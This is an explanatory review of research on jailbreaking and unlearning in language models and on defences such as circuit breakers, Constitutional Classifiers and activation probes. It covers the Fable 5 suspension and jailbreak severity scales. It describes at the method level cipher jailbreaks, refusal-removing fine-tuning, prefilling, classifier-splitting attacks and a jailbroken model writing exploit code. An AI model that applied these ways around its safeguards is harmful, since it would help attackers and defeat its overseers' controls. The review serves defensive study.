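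Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at its maximum reasoning setting. The difference is smaller in percentage points (20.4 for Haiku and 7.1 for Opus) because Opus started from higher scores.

Much of the difference came from how well the models could decode ciphers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the question with a cipher, which a model had to decode before it could answer. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models and found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding success and task accuracy. Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

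This may also explain why the two studies' results differ. A cipher hides the question but preserves it, so a better model can recover it exactly. If PAIR's rewriting has changed or dropped part of a problem, even a better model can't recover the original. The Anthropic study applied every jailbreak through a fixed template, without a second model to rewrite the question, so its result may hold only for attacks that leave the question intact. The study also covers only one family of models.

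The drop in performance also varied with the type of task. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on the WMDP biology questions, which mostly test recall, and by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require more reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that five sets of questions are too few to establish a pattern. In a preliminary test on a longer autonomous task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. Jailbreaks may therefore degrade answers much less for an attacker who wants facts than for one who wants a long piece of work done well.

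Even a large jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, may offer little protection if the model is strong enough. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning still did better on every set of questions than unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model. Zhu and colleagues also report that at least one automated attack can get past deployed classifiers with little loss in answer quality. They conclude that developers should not count on the tax in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. That seems right, although most of the jailbreaks they tested do not defeat Anthropic's current classifiers, and harmless multiple-choice questions are only a proxy for the help an attacker would want.

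### Right answers that the model did not retain

When a recovery test is scored against an answer key, a confident wrong answer doesn't count as a success. But an unlearned model can give the right answer for reasons unrelated to what it retained.

Guessing is the simplest of these, and forcing the model to choose an option makes its effects harder to interpret. Łucki and colleagues score the letter the model rates most likely, so a slight preference counts as a full answer. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 26% on every question and splits the rest evenly between the other three. It will score 100%, the same as a model that is certain of every correct answer. An attacker with a real question has no list of options, and such a slight preference would probably not help them.

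An attack can also force the answer itself. Suppose a tester knows that the answer to a question is B and searches for a string that makes the model reply "B". The search might succeed even on a model that knows nothing about the subject, because it optimises for a letter. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by requiring every attack to work across many questions. The correct letter varies, so a single string can't raise the overall score much just by favouring one letter.

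In fine-tuning attacks, as with embeddings fitted to example pictures, the attacker's data may supply the missing knowledge. Unless the tester separates the training facts from the test facts, as Deeb and Roger did, the result depends on what the training data contained. Che and colleagues used biology papers from WMDP's forget or retain sets in some of their fine-tuning attacks and ordinary Wikipedia text in others. Recovery with the Wikipedia text is better evidence that the model had kept the knowledge, because that text is unlikely to contain many of the answers.

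### Whether unlearning only hides knowledge

Łucki and colleagues argue that existing unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does. They consider unlearning to have failed if even one attack recovers significant accuracy without reteaching the model the knowledge, and both RMU and NPO failed this test. Most of the attacks that worked on their refusal-trained DPO version also worked on the unlearned versions, and some recovered more accuracy from the RMU version than from the DPO one.

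This is a strong argument about the methods tested, because it compares versions of one model that are supposed to withhold the same knowledge. It doesn't show that the methods work the same way internally. The logit lens recovered much more from the DPO version than from the unlearned one, so unlearning had done more to remove the answers from the intermediate layers. That difference hardly matters to an attacker with the weights if other attacks restore the answers anyway.

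The standard in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, that restoring an ability should cost about as much as creating it, would make successful unlearning different in kind from refusal training. One way to express it is as a ratio:

restoration ratio = cost of restoring the ability / cost of creating it from scratch

Suppose that teaching a model to identify a hundred rare birds takes 10,000 labelled examples. If the model needs only 50 examples to regain the ability after unlearning, the ratio of relearning examples to original examples is 0.5%, and most of the ability was still there. If it needs about 10,000, the ratio is near 1 and the ability was gone. Unlearning could achieve a ratio near 1, but refusal training can't come close even in principle, because it leaves the ability in place.

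The standard is difficult to apply. To measure the resources needed to create an ability, a developer needs a comparable model that never acquired it, which may mean repeating an expensive training run with some of the data left out. *UNO* used such a control model for images, on a small scale. The resources can also be of different kinds, such as computation, data or expert labour, and an attacker may be short of only one of them.

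Meeting the standard would not always provide much protection, either. Anyone could restore a completely removed fact, such as an organisation's founding date, with a single sentence. Complete removal helps most with abilities that take substantial resources to build, but these are also the hardest to remove cleanly because they overlap with so much useful knowledge. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be only one part of a wider set of safeguards, partly because it is difficult to verify that it has worked.

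The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* describes a more modest ideal, in which the model still cannot show the unwanted behaviour when someone tries to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, or after a small amount of fine-tuning. A developer can check this without training another model, but has to decide how much fine-tuning counts as small.

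The two positions conflict less than they seem to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that researchers dispute whether any current method truly removes knowledge from the weights, so it doesn't contradict Łucki and colleagues' findings. They disagree more about partial success. Google DeepMind considers it worth having, particularly in closed models, while Łucki and colleagues count it as failure. Łucki and colleagues' stricter test seems more appropriate for open models, because one person can restore the capability and share the altered weights with everyone else.

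### Attacks on refusal and unlearning in the same study

In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that red-teams models commercially, tested both kinds of safety tuning with human attackers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Nathaniel Li had also led the work that produced WMDP and RMU. The experienced red-teamers had a chat window and no access to the model's internals. They could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked, while most automated attacks of the time did not use such open-ended conversations.

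To test refusals, the researchers used 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, against four defended versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Up to three red-teamers could try each request, for up to 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o judge then checked the successes. The red-teamers succeeded on more than 70% of requests against three of the defences, with a highest rate of 87.9%. They succeeded on 51.7% against the fourth, RR (representation rerouting), which is the method behind circuit breakers.

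Automated attacks succeeded on only 8.3% of requests against RR and 10.0% against LAT, even when a request counted as broken if any of six attacks worked. LAT is a defence that trains the model against disturbances to its activations, and the humans' success rate against it was 75.4%. Cygnet, a proprietary defence, had resisted automated attacks better than RR in its developers' tests, but the humans broke it more often than RR.

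To test unlearning, researchers took 43 biology questions from WMDP and put them to a model that had undergone RMU unlearning. They removed the answer options so the model couldn't simply guess a letter. Human attackers recovered 22 of the 43 answers (51.2%). The six automated attacks combined recovered 25.6%, and the best of them alone recovered 11.6%. The human attackers had only a chat window, so recovering unlearned knowledge doesn't always require access to the weights.

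These numbers don't show that unlearning withstands humans better than refusal training does. The red-teamers found the biology questions too hard to attempt in 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit, let them choose their own questions and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work. The researchers also graded the answers by hand. For these reasons, Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two success rates. The margin of error is also about 15 percentage points either way, because there were only 43 questions.

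Another possible source of error in a long conversation is that a person who knows the answer can lead the model to it, for example by objecting until it says the right thing. This is less likely here because the red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity, which the researchers suggest may also explain why they found recovery difficult. Having the same conversations with a model that had never learned the material would show how much of the answer came from the questions.

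Che and colleagues compared far more models, using both prompts and tampering. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to unlearn hazardous biology with eight methods and saved eight checkpoints per method. With one further public model, this made 65 unlearned models. They also tested nine versions of Llama 3 made by other developers, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and, for comparison, one trained to comply. They ran 11 attacks on every model. Five, including GCG and PAIR, worked through the prompt, and six changed the model's embeddings, activations or weights.

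The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and four of the unlearning methods. ELM (erasure of language memory) trains the model to behave like one unfamiliar with the subject, and TAR (tamper attack resistance) is meant to make the removal survive later fine-tuning. The last column gives a quality score for longer answers, out of 1.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
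|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The RR result shows most clearly why relying on prompts is risky. The best prompt attack raised RR's accuracy from 26% to 28%, a recovered fraction of about 5%, so a tester with only a chat window could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised accuracy to 66%, a recovered fraction of 91%. The other four methods reached at most 39% under prompt attacks and between 64% and 67% under tampering.

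TAR was the exception, but its resistance means little because its answers were very poor and often not fluent. A model that can barely answer anything will give an attacker little dangerous knowledge.

The tampering results combine attacks that used different data, so some of the recovery might come from biology papers in the fine-tuning set, but this can't account for much of it. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates, which is very little training for learning the answers to more than a thousand questions. In one test, a single update on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues did not measure how much training it would take to teach the material from scratch, but it is hard to believe that one update would be enough. These methods fall far short of Google DeepMind's standard.

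Tampering can also help predict what prompts might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, and it matched or beat a private set of prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might recover, but it isn't a guaranteed upper limit, since the private attacks did better on five models.

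The models trained to refuse were all vulnerable to tampering too, and fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts. Che and colleagues also looked for patterns in which attacks worked on which models. Three factors explained 89% of the variation among the unlearned models and 96% among the nine trained to refuse, which suggests that many attacks exploit related weaknesses. The 96% is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine models can't vary in many independent ways. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, so the result doesn't show that refusal training and unlearning share the same weaknesses. All the models also came from one version of Llama.

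### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

Researchers have changed models' weights to remove refusals for about as long as they have done so to recover unlearned knowledge. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied open Llama models and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. According to Che and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning on as few as ten examples jailbroke GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the models' safety training, though less, so a customer could weaken it by accident.

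A company that sells fine-tuning therefore loses some of the protection it gets from keeping its weights private. In a policy brief on this research, Stanford HAI (2024) argues that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

Checking customers' training data for harmful content may not stop fine-tuning from weakening a model's refusals. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), Guo, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned 13 open models on 1,000 harmless examples prepared to disrupt refusals, and three commercial models on a larger set. The share of harmful requests that the models handled safely fell by about 50 percentage points on average. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it fell from 94% to 34% on one standard set of requests.

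Plain fine-tuning on harmless data had a much less consistent effect. It lowered the same Llama's safety score only to 88% on that set of requests, but from 79% to 35% on another. A developer may therefore find much more or much less accidental damage depending on which requests it tests.

Despite the paper's title, this is a harmful-behaviour attack rather than a recovery attack, because the knowledge was already there. Guo and colleagues did not try to preserve the models' general abilities, so their safety scores don't show how useful the harmful answers were. Nikolić and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks largely kept the original accuracy, which suggests that removing refusals this way need not greatly reduce a model's abilities.

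Guo and colleagues altered examples from Alpaca, the same general instruction dataset that Khan and Sohel used to recover unlearned answers about fictional authors. Fine-tuning on Alpaca data can therefore be a jailbreak against one model and a recovery attack against another.

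## Defences against eliciting harm, 2024 to 2026

Developers first dealt with jailbreaks one at a time, by adding warnings to the prompt or training a model to refuse a known trick, but attackers could reword the trick or use a different one. By 2024, researchers were trying to train models to resist whole classes of attack, including attacks nobody had written yet. Some companies then put separate safety classifiers around their models, because they assumed a few attacks would always get past the model's training.

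### Training on attacks

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. As in the similar methods for concept erasure, searching for an attack that works alternates with training the model to resist it. The aim is to find the weights that minimise

average over requests of [the largest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change]

where the loss is high when the model complies with a request it should refuse.

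Suppose a search on the chatbot that declines limericks finds a string that raises the probability of an agreeable opening from 0.02 to 0.10. Training on that string brings the probability down to 0.01. A second search finds another string that reaches 0.06, and the developer trains on that too. Eventually the searches stop finding anything. The model may then be robust, or the searches may be too weak to find the strings that still work, as happened in concept erasure with the searches that used less compute.

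In adversarial training on text, most of the computation goes into searching for attack strings. At GCG's original settings, attacking 1,000 training requests separately would take 256 million test runs, and each round of training can make the old strings useless. Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids this search by disturbing the model's activations instead of its prompt. Activations, like pixels, can change by any small amount, so the program can follow the gradient directly. The trained model should then resist any prompt that would have had a similar effect on its activations.

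However, the disturbances used in training may not resemble the effects of real prompts. That may be why the LAT model that Li, Han and colleagues tested held up much better against automated attacks than against people. Similarly, when Anil and colleagues trained a model on short many-shot prompts, it gained little protection against longer ones.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, train the model on harmful replies instead of harmful prompts. The aim is to disrupt the model's activations whenever it starts to write such a reply. Jailbreak prompts vary widely in wording, but they are all meant to produce the same sort of reply, so it shouldn't matter which one was used.

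Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, give the loss as the sum of two parts:

loss = α × max(0, cos(**h**₀, **h**)) + ‖**r**₀ − **r**‖

Here **h**₀ and **h** are the activations for a harmful reply in the original model and in the model being trained, and **r**₀ and **r** are the corresponding activations for a harmless reply. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The first part of the loss therefore turns the activations for harmful replies away from their original direction. The second part keeps the activations for harmless replies where they were, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

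For example, suppose the original activations for a harmful reply are (3, 4). At the start of training the new model has the same activations, so the cosine is 1. If training moves them to (5, 0), the cosine falls to 0.6, and at (4, −3) it reaches zero. Turning them further would make the cosine negative, but the loss ignores negative values, so it would not fall any further. Circuit breakers therefore allow any new direction at least 90 degrees from the old one, whereas RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text towards one particular noise vector.

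### Unlearning as a defence against jailbreaks

Zhang and colleagues class both circuit breakers and RMU as unlearning, because both make harmful replies very improbable. To test whether such methods protect against requests outside the training data, they split 200 harmful requests from HarmBench in half, trained on one half and tested on both. The training data contained a harmful reply and a refusal for each request, and 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve general ability. It contained no jailbreak prompts.

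The table shows attack success rates on the unseen half for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Imitation means ordinary training on written refusals. Safe Unlearning is Zhang and colleagues' extension of NPO, which adds training on refusals and on harmless conversations. Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with a harmful opening. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model refused.

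| Training | Request alone | Ten handwritten jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 68% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 4.0% |
| Imitation | 17% | 54% | 68% | 69% | 88% | 4.4% |
| RMU | 0% | 1% | 8% | 9% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 4% | 3% | 7% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 29.6% |

Training models to imitate refusals hardly helped, which fits the evidence that this kind of training changes little beyond the first few words of a reply. Circuit breakers did much better and caused few extra false refusals on Llama, but they raised the false refusal rate on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral from 2.8% to 10.0%. Both models kept their general abilities. The first row probably overstates how vulnerable the models were at the start, because the researchers had fine-tuned that version on harmless conversations,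 which can weaken safety training.

The models were protected on unseen requests probably because they learned to avoid a general kind of reply. Zhang and colleagues call this protection a ripple effect, in which a model that unlearns how to steal also unlearns how to make a bomb, but the two subjects share few facts, so deleting one should not delete the other. Their own analysis also suggests that the models learned to avoid a kind of reply, since harmful and harmless replies form separate clusters in the original Llama's activations, and harmful replies tend to share openings and steps. The attacks that still worked often asked for something open-ended, such as a hateful opinion piece, which depends on no particular body of knowledge.

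The researchers also measured perplexity on prepared harmful replies. Circuit breakers raised it from 1.7 to about 1.8 million, so the model had become extremely unlikely to write those replies. It may still have had the information, since Che and colleagues' tampering attacks restored most of the accuracy that the same method had suppressed.

For a company that keeps its weights private, suppression may be enough if it withstands determined prompting. GCG and PAIR adjust their prompts to the model under attack, but neither accounts for how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, can break many published defences that did well in ordinary tests.

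### Forgetting everything else

*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the material it should keep, such as medical questions and answers, and makes it forget everything else. Most unlearning methods start from a list of what to remove, but no list can include every harmful request.

To represent everything else, they use text that the model writes itself, since this reflects what it knows. The loss is

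loss = λ × average log *P*(the model's own text) + (1 − λ) × average of −log *P*(the text to keep)

The first part falls as the model's next-word probabilities become more even, and it is lowest when every word is equally likely. Suppose a model has a four-word vocabulary, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average log probability of its own choices is −0.94, using natural logarithms. If training evens out the probabilities to 0.25 each, the average falls to −1.39 and the model writes at random. The second part keeps the model's predictions good for medical text.

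A program then checks how close the model's predictions are to random and, if they are close enough, returns a fixed refusal instead of gibberish. So the system still refuses, but the refusal doesn't depend on the model recognising harm.

Sasaki and colleagues tested Exclusive Unlearning on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 20 types of jailbreak prompt not used in training. On the smallest Llama, the jailbreaks originally succeeded on 52.5% of requests in one set and 51.1% in another. Exclusive Unlearning reduced these rates to 0.0% and 0.3%, while unlearning from a list of 40,000 harmful examples reduced them only to 21.0% and 22.9%. The researchers explain that jailbreaks make harmful requests look more like ordinary ones, so they escape a method that targets only the harmful region, whereas Exclusive Unlearning also removes the ordinary region.

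Medical ability mostly survived. The average score on four multiple-choice tests fell from 36.7% to 36.1% for the smallest Llama and from 50.6% to 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Other abilities declined much more. After training to preserve medical ability, the same OLMo model's score on school arithmetic problems fell from 71.3% to 0.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, slightly below chance.

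That loss of ability is far too large for a general assistant, as Sasaki and colleagues accept. They recommend the method for products with one well-defined subject. A company could also restrict such a product by putting a topic filter in front of an ordinary model, but the study did not include this option in its comparisons. Despite the loss of ability, the change was not permanent. Fine-tuning on 400 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate to about 40%, which suggests that the harmful abilities were still in the weights. All the jailbreaks in the test were fixed prompts, so the near-zero rates don't show how the method would perform against a search aimed at it.

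### Constitutional Classifiers

A safety classifier checks the main model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Its developer can update it without retraining the main model, and an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the best-known systems, Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025. The example below shows how it works, again using limericks in place of dangerous material.

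1. The developer writes a constitution, a set of rules in plain language about what the model may and may not help with. It might forbid writing limericks but allow sonnets and questions about the limerick's history.
2. A language model uses the rules to write many example requests and replies, both allowed and forbidden. These synthetic data can include forbidden requests in disguise, so the classifiers see more than plain ones.
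3. The developer trains two classifiers on the examples, one to read the user's prompt and one to read the model's reply.
4. The developer runs them on ordinary conversations and sets their thresholds so that they block only a small share.
5. In use, the input classifier can block a prompt before the model answers. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

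Harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones matter as much for training a classifier as the harmful ones do. Without them, the classifier could do well in training by blocking every mention of the subject.

Anthropic found that the classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, or about 440 successes, according to Kumari's newspaper overview *Explained* (November 2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on the successor system, reports that the original system also refused 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 of every million requests, and needed 23% more computing power.

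### Reading the question and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the older system by disguising or splitting up material so that neither classifier recognised it. Such attacks also make the model less capable, an effect known as the jailbreak tax, but the size of the effect varies. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so an attack that lowers performance less might well exist.

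The researchers therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the prompt. Without the prompt, a reply such as "Forty minutes at 180 degrees" could be about a cake or something else. The classifier first checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking the whole exchange as the reply grows.

This improved protection but used 50% more compute than the older system, because a larger model had to read the replies. To reduce the compute, Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter first-stage classifier that reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the heavier second stage. The first stage can be over-cautious because a false alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal. If the second check uses 1 unit of compute, the first uses a third of that, and 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage, the average is 0.33 + 0.10,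 or 0.43 units. In practice, total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, although a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of three by itself.

### Probes inside the model

The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which uses activations that the main model has already computed. For each token, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, then sums the results and a constant to get a score *z*. The estimated probability of harm is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For example, with activations of 2 and −1, weights of 0.5 and 1, and a constant of −1, *z* is −1 and the probability is 27%.

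Probes require very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe that judges each token separately would raise too many false alarms, so the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens during training. For example, with a window of four tokens, scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3 average −1, so the single high score doesn't trigger the alarm. Scores of 2, 3, 2 and 1 average 2, which gives a probability of 88%.

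Another difficulty is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful conversation may begin with the same harmless sentences as a harmless one. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give those shared sentences an intermediate probability of harm. The researchers instead weight each position by e^*z*, where *z* is its averaged score, so the positions that look most harmful dominate the loss. For averaged scores of −2, 0 and 3, the weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%. The probe can then treat a harmless opening as harmless, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation brings a large penalty.

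On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let roughly 1.4% of attacks through, nearly as few as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier, but the two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

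### How much the new system improved

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside red-teamers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack succeeded on a question if the reply met at least half as many of the judge's criteria as a reply from an unprotected model. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

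| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

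The reduction in compute is the clearest result. If the older system still added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%. The refusal rate improved less than the headline comparison with 0.38% implies, because the researchers' own version of the older system already refused only 0.073%. The new system's rate of 0.050% comes from a month in which its classifiers ran on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. These rates include any correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the rate of mistaken refusals.

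The evidence on robustness is weaker because vulnerabilities are so rare. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate, so reading the question and answer together very probably helps. It is much less certain that the last version is safer than the two before it. The questions and payments also changed between some of the tests.

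Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, and one attack did the same against the exchange classifier after 100 hours. No attack did so against the last two systems during the paid red-teaming, which lasted about 1,700 hours for the final version. However, Zhu and colleagues reported that automated search has since got past deployed classifiers. Experts outside the paid programme also used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version.

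Other companies use similar layers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system in which a fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, and a slower one then examines the conversation. Kumari reports that OpenAI is also developing classifiers that read a model's activations and can stop a reply or block tool use.

### What an attack costs

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, compared four commercial models under the same conditions in July 2026 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its staff broke known jailbreaks into basic components, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts covering weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an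 attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

The gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 240-fold. Some of the working components came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. It argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try another, so public safety depends largely on the capable models with the weakest defences.

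These estimates cover only the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Reusing one costs little, and sharing it costs nothing. FAR.AI also assumed an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

The two strong results also need some caution. FAR.AI had already red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may have fixed some of the weaknesses that the toolkit looks for. By 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, had pointed to a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.

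Along with the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard, which lists common attacks that any leading model should withstand using defences that other companies already run. The full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), treats failure as proof of outdated safeguards but does not treat a pass as proof of security. This is correct, since a test can only include attacks that the tester knows. A later comparison by the company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

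### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of organisations working on cyber defence could use Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the public, so its classifiers were the main safeguard preventing ordinary users from using those abilities.

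On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

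The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the government was concerned that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It later confirmed that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

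The concern was not unreasonable. If a jailbreak had unlocked the underlying model's full abilities, anyone could have used them against systems not yet repaired. The government could not know at first how much the technique would unlock, and waiting to find out might have allowed harm.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and it relied on making jailbreaks narrow or hard to produce and on monitoring for those that succeeded. It argued that no company could release new models if one narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

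In Anthropic's later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported behaviour gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have revealed, since the comparison covers only the flaws that the Amazon researchers found. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extremely strong, but most of the detailed public account comes from the company itself.

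The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and many of the prompts that OpenAI blocked in 2023 had worked again after rewording.

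Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. Suppose a classifier rates requests from 0 to 1 and most dangerous ones score above 0.6. Blocking everything above 0.3 catches many dangerous requests that the classifier has underrated, but it also blocks the harmless ones between 0.3 and 0.6. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score slightly may then work only for requests in the safety margin. Anthropic put the jailbreaks reported so far in this category. Anthropic says it later relaxed the separate biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests.

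### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute was partly about what should count as a serious jailbreak, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
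- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

The scores determine a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. A score of zero on the first question ends the assessment at level 0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a severe flaw in widely used software.

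Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released the first version of its own framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) notes that it closely resembles Anthropic's draft, though whether Anthropic helped write it is unconfirmed. The framework scores four similar factors from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure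 likelihood. Severity and likelihood together determine a rating from low to critical.

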